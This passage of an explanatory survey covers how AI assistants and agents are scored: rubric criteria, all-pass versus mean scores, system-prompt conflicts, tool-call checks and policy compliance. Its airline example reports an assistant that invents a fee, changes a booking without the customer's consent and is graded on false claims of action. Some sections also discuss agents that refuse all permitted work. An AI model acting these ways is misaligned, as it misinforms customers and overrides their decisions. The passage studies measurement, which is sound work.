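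The result also depends on who writes the criteria. In InFoBench, a subject expert writes both the request and the questions, and a second expert has to approve them. In *AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025), a test from Meta with 1,645 prompts, the same person also writes both the prompt and its criteria, so that the criteria match what that person meant. This is expensive, and *LIFT* (2026) points out that relying on experts limits how large a test can grow and how easily it can move to a new field.

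A language model can write criteria much more cheaply than experts can, but its criteria are often worse. He et al. trained a model to write them, and its lists matched the experts' lists with an F1 of 0.79. In *RubricBench* (2026), people picked the better of two answers 92% of the time when they used human-written criteria, and less often when they used criteria written by Gemini. In one case, the model-written criteria covered only literal obedience to the prompt, and an answer that broke safety rules passed.

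### Vague and unstated requirements

People can disagree about whether a response meets a criterion, even if an expert wrote the criterion. One of InFoBench's easier requests is for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews, and one of the questions used to score the response is whether the questionnaire is "helpful". Qin and colleagues found it difficult to get people to agree on what that means. *Autorubric* (2026) found disagreement over 27.9% of verdicts when a criterion called for critical analysis, such as weighing strengths and limitations, compared with 14–15% when it called for a list or a certain depth. The study sorted the criteria by keyword, so it does not show that rewording a vague criterion would have settled the disagreements.

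Replacing a vague criterion with a precise one can also change what it measures. If the airline wanted "a polite reply" and a tester rewrote this as "thanks the customer and offers further help", graders would probably agree more often. But they would also agree that the assistant's 81-word reply is polite, even though many customers would find it tiresome.

Some requirements are only implied. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models meet them in conversations of up to ten turns. In one, a user asks for a dinner restaurant and mentions that his girlfriend has a nut allergy. Later he asks for dessert recipes to make for her. A recipe with nuts is clearly a failure, even though he doesn't mention the allergy again.

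A judge model can miss the allergy just as the tested model can. When Sirdeshmukh and colleagues gave judge models the whole conversation and asked them to grade the final answer, the verdicts matched those of experienced human raters only 36% of the time. Agreement rose to 93% when a person wrote one specific question for the judge to answer about each conversation, in this case whether any of the recipes contains nuts. The person writing the question does the difficult part, noticing what matters, so the judge only has to read the recipes. However, the judge doesn't assess anything the question leaves out, such as whether the recipes work.

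Other tests write the unstated requirements into the rubric. *LifeSearch* (2026), a test of research agents, labels each criterion as an explicit request or an implicit but reasonable expectation. It also marks each one as a must-have or a nice-to-have and gives it a weight. *Jais 2* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic-centred models, requires a reply to meet some implicit requirements before it can earn any credit. A reply in the wrong language scores zero, however many explicit instructions it follows.

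### Averaging the criteria or requiring all of them

Once there are verdicts on the separate criteria, a tester can report the average or count only the answers that meet every one. Garre, Ritchie and colleagues (2026), in *GDP.pdf*, do both. Their test has 100 questions about professional documents such as leases, insurance policies and floor plans, with 1,275 criteria in total. If $g_{ij}$ is 1 when a model's answer to question $i$ meets criterion $j$, and the question has $K_i$ criteria, the two scores for $N$ questions are

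$$\text{mean pass} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{1}{K_i}\sum_{j=1}^{K_i} g_{ij}, \qquad \text{all-pass} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\prod_{j=1}^{K_i} g_{ij}$$

The product is 1 only if every criterion is met. Surge AI, the company that created the test, published both scores for the same models:

| Model | Mean pass | All-pass |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 76.8% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.9% | 23% |
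| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.1% | 17% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 73.0% | 14% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 51.0% | 2% |
| Nova 2 Pro | 40.0% | 2% |

The top two models swap places, although their 0.2-point gap in the mean is too small to matter. The bottom of the table differs more, because Mistral Large 3 meets far more criteria than Nova 2 Pro but has the same all-pass score.

Much of the distance between the columns is arithmetic. If a model meets each of ten criteria independently 95% of the time, it meets all ten with probability

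$$0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$$

The all-pass score falls from 86% with three criteria to 21% with thirty, so all-pass scores are not comparable between tests with rubrics of different lengths.

Real failures aren't independent, though. If GPT-5.5 had an independent 77% chance of meeting each criterion, it would meet all of the roughly 13 criteria on a typical GDP.pdf question only 3% of the time. Its actual score is 25%. Some rubrics are probably shorter, and failures probably cluster, since a model that reads the wrong row of a table will miss several criteria at once but may meet them all on the next question.

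AdvancedIF requires all criteria too, and the length of its rubrics affects how to read its results. These are for models with extended reasoning:

| Instructions | Average criteria | GPT-5 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many in one request | 7.4 | 86.9% | 83.4% | 75.9% |
| Carried over from earlier turns | 6.1 | 73.9% | 73.3% | 61.8% |
| In the system prompt | 9.8 | 72.8% | 67.3% | 53.8% |

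A system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the model gets before the user's first message. Longer rubrics may partly explain the low scores in the last row. Rubric length can't explain the scores in the middle row, where the rubrics are shortest, so remembering instructions over a conversation does seem harder than following many at once.

Whether all-pass scoring is too harsh depends on what the failed criterion is about. Artificial Analysis' *GDP.pdf Benchmark* shows an answer about the Ehlers-Danlos syndromes, a group of connective-tissue disorders. The answer meets 10 of 11 criteria (90.9%) but lists a related condition as a separate subtype, so under all-pass it gets the same score as a blank answer. Another question asks for the first five companies to offer paid bereavement leave, and a footnote changes one company's date and removes it from the list. An answer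 that ignores the footnote may get most of the names right, but it will misinform anyone who relies on the list.

Averaging the scores for each criterion can give an empty answer some credit. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a similar test with spreadsheets, has some criteria that forbid things, and an empty answer meets all of them. Each rubric also has at least one criterion that requires content, so an empty answer never passes as a whole.

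The average seems better for finding where a model goes wrong, or for work that a person will check and correct. All-pass is closer to what a buyer needs to know if nobody will check the answers. But all-pass is also more sensitive to errors by the judge model. If the judge wrongly rejected 1% of the criteria that an answer met, about 12% of perfect answers to a typical GDP.pdf question would fail.

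All-pass scores on GDP.pdf have risen slowly. GPT-6.1 Sol leads Surge AI's newer leaderboard with 35%, and Gemini 4 Neon leads Artificial Analysis's with 33.4%. The two lists are not comparable because Surge AI gives each model the original PDF, while Artificial Analysis supplies extracted text and page images and uses a different judge. As with SimpleQA, the scores don't measure how often models fail in ordinary use, because Garre and colleagues kept only questions on which at least two leading models had made a serious mistake.

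### When the operator and the user disagree

Suppose the customer had asked the airline's assistant to answer in Spanish, but the airline has told it to write in English. Any reply will disobey either the customer or the airline. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) separates the question of whether a model follows a given instruction from the question of which instruction should prevail when two sources conflict. Testers usually settle the second question in advance by ranking the sources, with the operator's system prompt above the user's messages.

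*Hierarchical Alignment* (2026) gives models conflicting instructions and uses tests that a program can check. In one test, the system prompt forbids commas and the user asks for at least three, and only a reply without commas is correct. The study also reports how often a model follows the system prompt, follows the user, refuses, or tries to partly satisfy both. These rates are more useful than a single score because a model that refuses needs a different fix from one that always obeys the user.

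Models differ widely in whether they follow the system prompt or the user when the two conflict. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, others favoured the user, and for the rest it made no difference which channel an instruction came through. A model that always obeys the user would score 0 for following the system prompt on such a test, even though it follows an instruction every time. The study's 41 conflicts concern only formatting, wording and style, so a model that follows the user on those might still follow the system prompt on safety.

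Judge models are a poor choice for grading conflicts between the system prompt and the user. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) found that they tended to prefer answers that followed the user and broke the system prompt. On examples from one set with many such conflicts, most judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A tester can avoid this by grading with a program where possible, or by writing the priority into the criterion ("the reply is in English, even if the customer asks for another language"). The airline then has to decide whether it wants that rule, which it may not if many of its customers speak only Spanish.

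### The flight-change reply

The airline gave its assistant four instructions for replies, and none of them conflicts with what the customer asked for. (Its rule about getting an explicit yes is about an action, so it belongs to policy compliance.)

| Instruction | Reply | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Write under 60 words | 81 words | No |
| Write in English | English | Yes |
| State the fee | "The fee for this change is €40" | Yes |
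| End with the booking reference | K7M2QX | Yes |

The reply meets 3 of the 4 instructions, so its adherence score is 0.75 and its all-pass score is 0. The third instruction counts as met because the reply states a fee, although the assistant invented the amount. A program that checks for a sum in euros would mark this instruction as met, and so would a judge model given only the reply and the instruction.

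Changing the reply shows how little this score has to do with truth:

| Reply | Adherence | Correct fee? |
|---|---|---|
| As sent, with €40 | 0.75 | No |
| As sent, but with €65 | 0.75 | Yes |
| Without pleasantries, with €40 | 1.00 | No |
| Without pleasantries, admits that it hasn't looked up the fee | 0.75 | None given |

Correcting the fee doesn't raise the score, but deleting the pleasantries makes it perfect even though the reply still misinforms the customer. The honest reply in the last row scores lower than the reply with an invented fee in the row above it. As with accuracy on factual questions, guessing scores higher than admitting you don't know.

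A tester could rewrite the criterion as "states the fee as €65". The reply as sent would then meet 2 of 4 criteria and score 0.50. GDP.pdf takes this approach, with criteria that name the facts an answer must contain. AdvancedIF, by He and colleagues, instead avoids prompts that overlap with factuality, so that it measures only whether a model follows instructions. Naming the facts makes the score more useful to the airline, but a low score then doesn't show whether the assistant ignored an instruction or got a fact wrong. Separate criteria for stating a fee and for getting it right would preserve that distinction.

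A GDP.pdf rubric covers only the facts its author thought of, and the judges do not see the source document, so an answer could meet every criterion and still contain an invented statement about something else. Artificial Analysis addresses this in Harvey LAB-AA, its version of a legal test, by also checking each piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion.

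## How is the correctness of tool use scored?

The airline's four instructions apply only to the assistant's reply. To find out what the assistant did in the booking system, a tester has to look at its tool calls. A tool call has three parts: the name of the tool, the arguments the agent gives it, and the result that comes back. The fee lookup that the assistant skipped might have looked like this:

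`look_up_fee(booking="K7M2QX", new_day="Tuesday")` → €65

Ouajdi, Papotti and colleagues (2026), in *Execution-First Synthetic Tool-Use Trace Generation for LLM Agents*, write an agent's calls as a list of such triples, with $T$ for the tool, $x$ for the arguments and $y$ for the result:

$$\tau = [(T_1, x_1, y_1), \dots, (T_m, x_m, y_m)]$$

A tester can check whether each tool call is valid, whether it is the right call, whether the whole sequence of calls is acceptable, or only whether the final result, such as a booking, is correct. The same behaviour can pass some of these checks and fail others.

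### Can the call run?

*MCP-Bench* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 104 tasks with 250 working tools from 28 servers. The servers use the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to software. In one task, a user wants a week-long camping trip from Denver, with driving times, park alerts and campsites. The request doesn't name any tools, and ten irrelevant servers add more than 100 tools that the agent has to ignore.

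A program first checks whether each tool exists, whether the arguments fit the tool's schema, and whether the call runs. The schema lists the arguments a tool accepts and their types. "Tuesday" is valid if the fee lookup accepts any text as the day, but if it accepts only dates, the agent has to write "2026-12-08". The program also checks that any call that needs the result of another call comes after it.

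The first three checks can each give a rate, but the rates depend on which calls the tester counts. Suppose an agent makes 20 calls. One names a tool that doesn't exist, two of the other 19 have arguments of the wrong type, and one of the remaining 17 fails when it runs.

| Check | Share of all calls | Share of calls that passed the previous check |
|---|---|---|
| Tool exists | 19/20 = 95% | 19/20 = 95% |
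| Arguments fit the schema | 17/20 = 85% | 17/19 = 89% |
| Call runs | 16/20 = 80% | 16/17 = 94% |

The middle column shows how many calls have passed every check so far, and the right-hand column shows where the agent's calls fail. A run may also fail because of a problem with the server, such as an outage.

A valid call can still be wrong. Both of the airline assistant's calls would pass all three checks, and so would a call that moved the flight to Wednesday. Wang and colleagues therefore add a judge model that scores task completion, tool use and planning. They make the scores more stable by shuffling the judge's prompts and averaging the results.

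### Is it the right call?

If the tester knows which call the agent should make, a program can compare it with the call the agent made. Comparing them as plain text is too strict, because an extra space or a different order of named arguments would count as an error. The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), a widely used test, compares syntax trees instead. A syntax tree puts the tool's name at the top and each argument with its value below, so the program can check each part separately.

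The comparison still depends on the reference. "Tue" and "Tuesday" are different values in a syntax tree, so the tester has to list both if the tool accepts both. Optional arguments cause a similar problem, because an agent may omit them or write out their default values.

BFCL's third version also covers multi-turn workflows. Wang and colleagues object that its tools mostly work in isolation, so the tasks either need few steps or string together calls that don't naturally belong together. In a connected task, whether a call is right can depend on what came before it. For example, the same call to change the customer's booking is correct only if the assistant has already looked up the fee.

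### Comparing whole sequences

Google's ADK compares the agent's calls with a list of expected calls in one of three ways. EXACT, the default, allows no missing, extra or reordered calls. IN_ORDER allows extra calls between the expected ones. ANY_ORDER allows extra calls and ignores the order. The score is averaged over the turns, so an agent whose calls fail to match in one turn out of four gets 0.75.

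F1 gives partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that were expected, and recall is the share of the expected calls that the agent made. Edit distance gives partial credit too, but takes order into account. It is the smallest number of calls that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one sequence into the other. Michelakis, Hadjiyiannis and Stamoulis (2025), in *CORE*, turn it into a similarity between 0 and 1. For sequences $x$ and $y$ with edit distance $d$,

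$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \frac{2d}{|x| + |y| + d}$$

where $|x|$ and $|y|$ are the numbers of calls.

All these methods can fail an agent for taking a different valid path. For example, an agent might look up a booking and the fee before changing the booking. If both lookups need only the booking reference, the agent can do them in either order. But if the tester wrote down only the order that starts with the booking, an agent that looks up the fee first can be marked wrong.

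CORE avoids this problem by describing all the acceptable paths as a finite automaton, which is a set of states with rules for moving between them. From the start, B leads to a state where the assistant has the booking, and F leads to one where it has the fee. The other lookup then leads to a state where it has both, and C leads to the end only from that state. If the current state has no rule for a call, the call counts as harmful and the automaton stays in the same state. CORE drops repeated lookups that change nothing, then compares the assistant's path with the most similar acceptable one.

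The table shows five sequences. BFCB ends with an extra lookup to confirm the change, CBF changes the booking before looking anything up, and the airline's assistant followed BC. In all five, the flight ends up on Tuesday.

| Method | BFC | FBC | BFCB | CBF | BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptable? | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| EXACT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| IN_ORDER | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ANY_ORDER | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
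| Unordered F1 | 1 | 1 | 0.86 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Similarity to BFC | 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CORE's path score | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Final state | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

EXACT and IN_ORDER wrongly fail FBC. ANY_ORDER and F1 give full marks to both FBC and CBF, although the fee lookup in CBF comes too late to be useful. Similarity to the single reference ranks the assistant's BC above the valid FBC. Only CORE's path score gives 1 to all three acceptable sequences and less than 1 to the other two.

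The assistant made two of the three calls it needed and no unnecessary ones, so its precision is 1, its recall is 2/3 (0.67) and its F1 is 0.80. The missing call would have prevented the invented fee, but F1 would be the same if the assistant had skipped the booking lookup instead.

CORE's other scores describe the bad paths in more detail. The harmful-call rate is the share of the remaining calls that were harmful: 1/3 for CBF and 1/2 for BC. Another score gives more weight to early mistakes, because they can spoil the steps that follow. If $m_k$ is 1 when call $k$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, then for $N$ calls numbered from 0,

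$$\text{prefix score} = 1 - \frac{1-\beta}{1-\beta^N}\sum_{k=0}^{N-1} m_k\,\beta^k$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, the prefix score is 0.43 for CBF and 0.67 for BC. CBF scores worse, despite its lower harmful-call rate, because its harmful call came first. Efficiency is the length of an acceptable path divided by the number of calls the agent made, which is 3/4 for BFCB. It is undefined for BC, which is shorter than any acceptable path, so skipping a necessary step can't count as efficient.

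These results depend on how the tester builds the automaton. If its states record only the contents of the database, neither lookup changes the state, so CORE drops both. All five sequences then shrink to C and score 1. The tester also has to list the possible calls in advance, and a call with one wrong argument counts as a complete mismatch. This is manageable for a farm rover that waters three plants, one of the examples Michelakis and colleagues use, but difficult for an agent that writes its own search queries.

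A written rule may be enough when only one part of the order matters. ADK can give a judge model criteria such as "the agent looks up the fee before it changes the booking". This would separate the good and bad sequences in the table without an automaton, if the judge reads the calls correctly. Exact matching is more useful for checking whether an update has changed an agent's established behaviour. A failure shows that the sequence changed, but someone still has to decide whether the new one is acceptable.

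### Checking the final state

τ-bench, the airline and shop test that Yao and colleagues created, avoids comparing paths altogether. The agent can look up whatever it likes, in any order, as long as the database ends up correct. A language model plays the customer, so the conversation differs from run to run, but each task's instructions are supposed to allow only one correct outcome. To find ambiguous tasks, Yao and colleagues ran each shop task more than 40 times and checked those that the agent seldom or never solved.

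The airline assistant's final-state score is 1 because the flight is on Tuesday, as it would be after the correct sequence. If the tester had also listed "65" as a string the assistant's messages must contain, the task's reward would be 1 × 0 = 0, because the assistant invented a figure of €40 instead. If the tester had checked only the booking, the reward would be 1, even though the assistant didn't wait for the customer to say yes.

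Michelakis and colleagues object to judging agents by the final state alone because this can miss temporary damage. For example, an agent may transfer money to the wrong account and then reverse the transfer. The final balances are correct, but a network failure between the two calls would have left the money in the wrong account. Scoring only the final state also gives no partial credit, so an agent that makes one wrong call at the end scores the same as one that does everything wrong.

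Some tests check for particular events without prescribing the full sequence of steps. According to *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), *ToolSandbox* has intermediate and final milestones that an agent must reach, and events that must not happen. In the airline example, "fee looked up" could be a milestone and "booking changed before the fee lookup" a forbidden event, so the tester would not have to choose between BFC and FBC.

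Even a simple comparison of databases can be unfair if the task is faulty. While making a Japanese version of τ-bench, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026, *J-tau*) found that about 10% of its airline and shop tasks were invalid. In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which to use, so the agent can match the reference only by chance. On six airline tasks that needed repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 28% in the original English and 78% in the repaired Japanese version. Each figure is based on only 18 runs. The change of language doesn't explain the rise, since the model did worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repairs.

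Yano and colleagues found a larger problem in how τ-bench's software handled empty replies and badly formatted tool calls. It treated them as technical faults, retried them up to three times, and left the run out of the results if they persisted. Half of the 150 airline runs of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, ended with empty replies, yet the model scored 93.3%. That matches 70 successes in the remaining 75 runs, which would be 47% of all 150. When they counted empty and malformed outputs as failures, the score was 28.7%. It was probably lower than 47% because retries could no longer turn failed runs into successes. The correction made little difference to the strongest models, which seldom make these errors.

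These are some results from the corrected Japanese version, averaged over three runs per task. In the telecom tasks, the customer also has tools, and the agent must explain how to use them.

| Model | Airline | Shop | Telecom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 90.7% | 84.5% | 99.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 89.3% | 81.6% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 84.7% | 83.0% | 90.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 83.3% | 85.1% | 96.2% |
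| Kimi-K3 | 70.0% | 49.1% | 67.0% |

Kimi-K3's low scores are partly due to τ-bench's instructions, which mention JSON. In Japanese, this often led the model to write its messages to the customer in JSON too, which counted as a failure. In English, it scored 82.5% on the shop tasks under the same scoring rule.

The leading models have little room left to improve on the telecom tasks, but newer τ-bench benchmarks are harder. Sierra, the developer of τ-bench, has released τ³-bench, which adds voice conversations and tasks that require searching company documents. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) describes the banking tasks, in which an agent has to find the relevant rules among about 700 linked documents before it changes an account. On Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3%, ahead of Grok 4.6 with 50.7%. In *τ-Voice*, GPT-5 completed 85% of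 the tasks in text, while voice agents completed 31% to 51% in clean audio conditions. The voice agents run on different models, so speech alone does not explain the gap.

Scores from different releases of the same test may not be comparable. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) traces the changes in τ²-bench, the version that introduced the telecom tasks. In release 0.2.0, the shop tasks combined the database check with a search for required information. In 112 of the 114 shop tasks, release 1.0.0 (March 2026) replaced that search with written statements for a judge model to check, although only 40 tasks have any. The release also changed the correct actions or the customer's instructions in some tasks but kept the same task numbers.

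### Succeeding every time

An airline that handles thousands of requests needs an assistant that succeeds every time, not just most of the time. Yao and colleagues measure this with pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all $k$ independent runs of a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. If every task has a 90% chance of success per run, the chance of eight successes in a row is

$$0.9^8 \approx 0.43$$

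To succeed eight times in a row with 90% probability, the agent would need a success rate of about 98.7% per run.

A tester doesn't know the true success rate and has to estimate pass^k from a limited number of runs. If a task has $n$ runs and $c$ of them succeed, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs that contain only successes:

$$\text{pass}^k = \mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}\left[\binom{c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}\right]$$

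$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to choose $k$ runs out of $n$, and $\mathbb{E}_{\text{task}}$ is the average over tasks. With 9 successes in 10 runs, 9 of the 45 possible groups of eight runs contain only successes, so the estimate is 9/45, or 0.20.

This is consistent with the 0.43 above because an agent with a 90% success rate doesn't always get exactly 9 successes out of 10. It gets 10 out of 10 about 35% of the time, for an estimate of 1, and 9 out of 10 about 39% of the time, for an estimate of 0.20. Averaged over all possible results, the estimate is 0.43. Raising the observed success rate to the eighth power instead would give too high a figure on average.

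The score also depends on how the failures are spread over the tasks. Suppose one agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, while another always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth. Both succeed 90% of the time on average, but pass^8 is 43% for the first and 90% for the second. The second agent is easier to manage because the airline can send the tenth kind of request to a person.

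Real agents fall somewhere in between. In 2024, GPT-4o solved about 61% of τ-bench's shop tasks on a single run, but its pass^8, the chance of solving the same task in all eight of eight runs, was about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been only 2%, so GPT-4o must have solved some tasks almost every time and others hardly ever.

pass^k differs from pass@k, which measures the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. With a 90% success rate per run, pass@8 is practically 100%. That is a reasonable measure for writing code if a program can test eight attempts and keep one that works. An airline can't change a customer's flight eight times and keep the best result.

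Princeton HAL's *τ-bench (airline, clean)*, a leaderboard for a corrected set of τ-bench's airline tasks, lists accuracy separately from reliability and consistency, so a buyer can see whether two equally accurate agents are equally dependable.

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has a similar requirement, but its questions are easy and involve no tools. It groups its 544 prompts into families of four related versions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of a picture have no steam rising from them. To get credit for a family, a model has to be right consistently, across repeated runs and across the related versions.

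The top five models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single run, and scored 100% when one success in four tries was enough. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right every time. According to Rojas, the best model was OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, ahead of GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 Neon. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

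Questions about images accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less on these than on text. As with SimpleQA, the questions are not a random sample. Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries, and they wanted failures that people would find surprising.

### Invented tools and imaginary actions

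An agent can also hallucinate in its tool calls, for example by calling a tool that doesn't exist. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, count two kinds of error. The selection error rate, $s$, is the share of requests for which the model picks an unavailable or wrong tool. The usage error rate, $u$, is the share of the remaining requests for which it invents an argument name or gives a wrong value. The combined rate is

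$$s + (1-s)\,u$$

If a model picks the wrong tool 20% of the time and makes a usage error in 25% of the other cases, the combined error rate is 20% + 80% × 25% = 40%. Adding the two rates would give 45%, which is too high because the 25% applies only to the 80% of requests with the right tool. A change in tool selection can also alter the usage-error rate by changing which requests count towards it. Qi and colleagues checked for this by comparing usage errors on the requests for which every method had picked the right tool.

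They tested five methods for reducing these errors, and each worked on the tool descriptions its developers had tuned it on. They then changed the descriptions, always leaving one correct tool available. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with and without Gorilla, one of the five methods, which trains a model to consult tool documentation.

| Change to the tools | Original model | With Gorilla |
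|---|---|---|
| None | 22.8% | 13.2% |
| Equivalent tool with a different name | 50.4% | 58.9% |
| Description rewritten | 31.6% | 34.5% |
| Arguments renamed | 46.2% | 44.3% |
| Name, description and arguments changed | 59.6% | 66.9% |
| Similar but unsuitable tools added | 38.0% | 42.3% |
| Average | 41.4% | 43.4% |

Qi and colleagues call this pattern "hallucination escape", because reducing errors in one setting increases them in others. For example, after a tool's name changes, the model may still use its old name. To find out why, the researchers removed the list of tools and asked models several times which tool they would use. The models tended to name the same one each time, and they made more errors when that preference conflicted with the tools available. The five methods had strengthened these preferences.

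The average should be read with care because it gives equal weight to the six settings and mixes selection errors with combined rates, which appear only in the two rows with changed arguments. It rose by only 0.1 to 2.0 points across both models and all five methods. This suggests that the methods failed to help overall, but is weaker evidence that they did much harm. A company that never changes its tools would still benefit from the improvement in the first row, but one that adds or renames tools should test the agent again afterwards. Both models are small, with eight or nine billion parameters, so the rates are weak evidence about the leading models.

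*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucination more narrowly, as an action that rests on invented or misread information. If an agent picks an unsuitable tool because it doesn't know the software, that isn't necessarily a hallucination under this definition, but Qi and colleagues would count it in their hallucination rate. Zhang and colleagues sort hallucinated actions by whether they contradict the instructions, the agent's earlier actions, or what the agent can currently see.

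In one example, an agent has to send passwords to two colleagues. After writing to Mike, it tries to open the chat with Mark, but the click fails and Mike's chat stays on the screen. The agent assumes the click worked and sends Mark's password to Mike.

Such failures are hard to reproduce because an agent may take a different path on the next run. MIRAGE-Bench therefore freezes the situation just before the risky decision and asks the model only for its next action. A judge model then compares the action with the instructions, the history and the current screen. The judge has separate grading instructions for each of six kinds of risky situation, such as a failed click, an impossible goal or a question outside the agent's task. Every model faces the same decision, which makes comparisons fairer. But the method can't show how often an agent would get into that situation by itself, or whether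 it would notice the mistake a step later.

An agent may also claim to have done something it hasn't. Suppose the airline's booking tool had returned an error and the assistant had still written "We have moved your flight to Tuesday". A final-state check would catch this, because the flight would still be on its old day. It would not catch a false claim such as "I have checked the fee for you", because looking up a fee doesn't change the database. To catch that, a tester has to compare the reply with the list of calls. ADK's hallucination check can do this, since its judge model is given the agent's calls and their results as well as its reply.

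The assistant's actual reply makes one claim about its own actions, that it moved the flight, and a successful call supports it. Both of its calls used real tools with valid arguments. A hallucination rate computed only from an agent's calls would therefore be 0%, even though the assistant invented the fee because it skipped a call. MIRAGE-Bench includes a similar case, in which a colleague asks an agent how long something will take and the agent answers "1-2 weeks" without any basis. The benchmark's judge would probably flag the €40 fee too, because it compares the agent's answer with what the agent knew at the time.

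## How is compliance with a policy scored?

The airline's assistant broke its one rule about actions by changing the booking without the customer's explicit yes. Checking the final booking or comparing tool calls misses this, because the yes would have been in a message from the customer. To score compliance, a tester has to compare the agent's actions with the rules and the surrounding conversation.

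### From a written policy to a check

For each rule, the tester has to decide what it requires, when it applies, and what in the trajectory would show a breach:

| Part | The airline's rule |
|---|---|
| Requirement | An explicit yes from the customer |
| When it applies | At every call that changes a booking |
| Evidence of a breach | No message in which the customer agrees to the change, between the assistant's description of it and the call |

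Numbering the rules helps with a longer policy. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) gives each item in a policy document an ID, and a judge model lists the IDs of the items that a test scenario violates.

One rule may need several checks. Zapier's *AutomationBench AI benchmark leaderboard* describes a task where an agent must report a sale to the right team. An email contains the routing policy, which assigns a team to each size of customer and requires another team to be told about customers with a serious open support case. Three of the task's six checks require something, such as an email to the executive team with the correct amount. The other three forbid emails to teams that should not get one, since an agent could otherwise pass by emailing everyone.

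A language model can turn a policy into rules, but the rules need checking. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) had a model do this for the policies in τ²-bench. The model turned "authenticate the user before any action" into a rule that blocked every tool until the user was authenticated, including the two tools needed for authentication. It also required the customer's confirmation for eight tools that only read data. A program that compared the rules with the tools' schemas repaired or rejected 37% of the proposed airline rules and 13% of the shop rules. A tester who scored agents against the unchecked rules would count some compliant actions as breaches.

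Sometimes the trajectory doesn't contain the evidence needed to detect a violation. Wu and Gong (2026), in *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents*, describe a user who asks an assistant to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files is restricted to HR and management, but nothing the assistant can see shows this. A judge model that reads only the trajectory would miss the breach too, so the tester needs the company's records of who may see which file.

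### Breaches, occasions and wrongful refusals

Three quantities are easy to confuse: breaches per run, breaches per occasion where the rule applied, and wrongful refusals. Suppose an airline forbids changes to its cheapest tickets, and 200 customers contact its assistant. Of these, 100 only ask questions, 80 ask for a change the policy allows, and 20 ask to change one of the cheapest tickets.

| Assistant | Breaches per run | Breaches per occasion | Wrongful refusals |
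|---|---|---|---|
| Makes 8 forbidden changes, refuses 4 allowed ones | 8/200 = 4% | 8/20 = 40% | 4/80 = 5% |
| Makes every change | 20/200 = 10% | 20/20 = 100% | 0/80 = 0% |
| Refuses every change | 0/200 = 0% | 0/20 = 0% | 80/80 = 100% |

The assistant that refuses everything has a perfect score in the first two columns but is useless. The first column also depends on what customers ask. If another 200 customers asked questions without requesting any changes, the first assistant's rate would fall from 4% to 2%, although it would still make 40% of the forbidden changes that customers requested.

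Wu and Gong test models on 60 risky cases and 60 safe ones with similar actions. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, committed breaches in 54 to 59 of the risky cases and made errors in 2 to 8 of the safe ones (not necessarily all refusals). Dividing the breaches by all 120 cases would give 45% to 49%, half the rate for risky cases alone. The breach rates are high partly because the test hides the deciding facts from the models, so they are weak evidence of whether a model would obey a rule it could apply.

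Some testers count only the occasions when the agent acts. Yu and colleagues divide the number of breaches by the number of calls that change something. On the airline tasks, Llama-3.3-70B broke a rule in 359 of 413 such calls, or 87%. When a program blocked calls that broke the extracted rules, it broke a rule in 2 of 28, or 7%. But the agent also made 385 fewer changes, and the rate alone can't show how many of those would have been legitimate. Task success rose, so the blocking probably prevented more bad changes than good ones. The rate is undefined for an agent that never changes anything, because the number of calls is zero.

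Repeated breaches raise another choice. Say an agent changes four bookings without a yes and reveals another customer's address once, all in one conversation. *PROBE* (2026), which trains a model to look for breaches, gives three ways to count them. Let $v_{i,k}$ be 1 if the agent breaks rule $i$ at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\sigma_i$ be the severity of rule $i$:

$$\text{raw} = \sum_{k}\sum_i v_{i,k}, \qquad \text{distinct} = \sum_i \max_k v_{i,k}, \qquad \text{weighted} = \sum_i \sigma_i \max_k v_{i,k}$$

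The raw count is 5 and the distinct count is 2. If revealing an address has a severity of 3 and a missing "yes" has a severity of 1, the weighted count is 4. The raw count is closest to the number of customers or bookings affected, but a single rule that the agent breaks constantly can account for most of it.

### Objectives and guardrails

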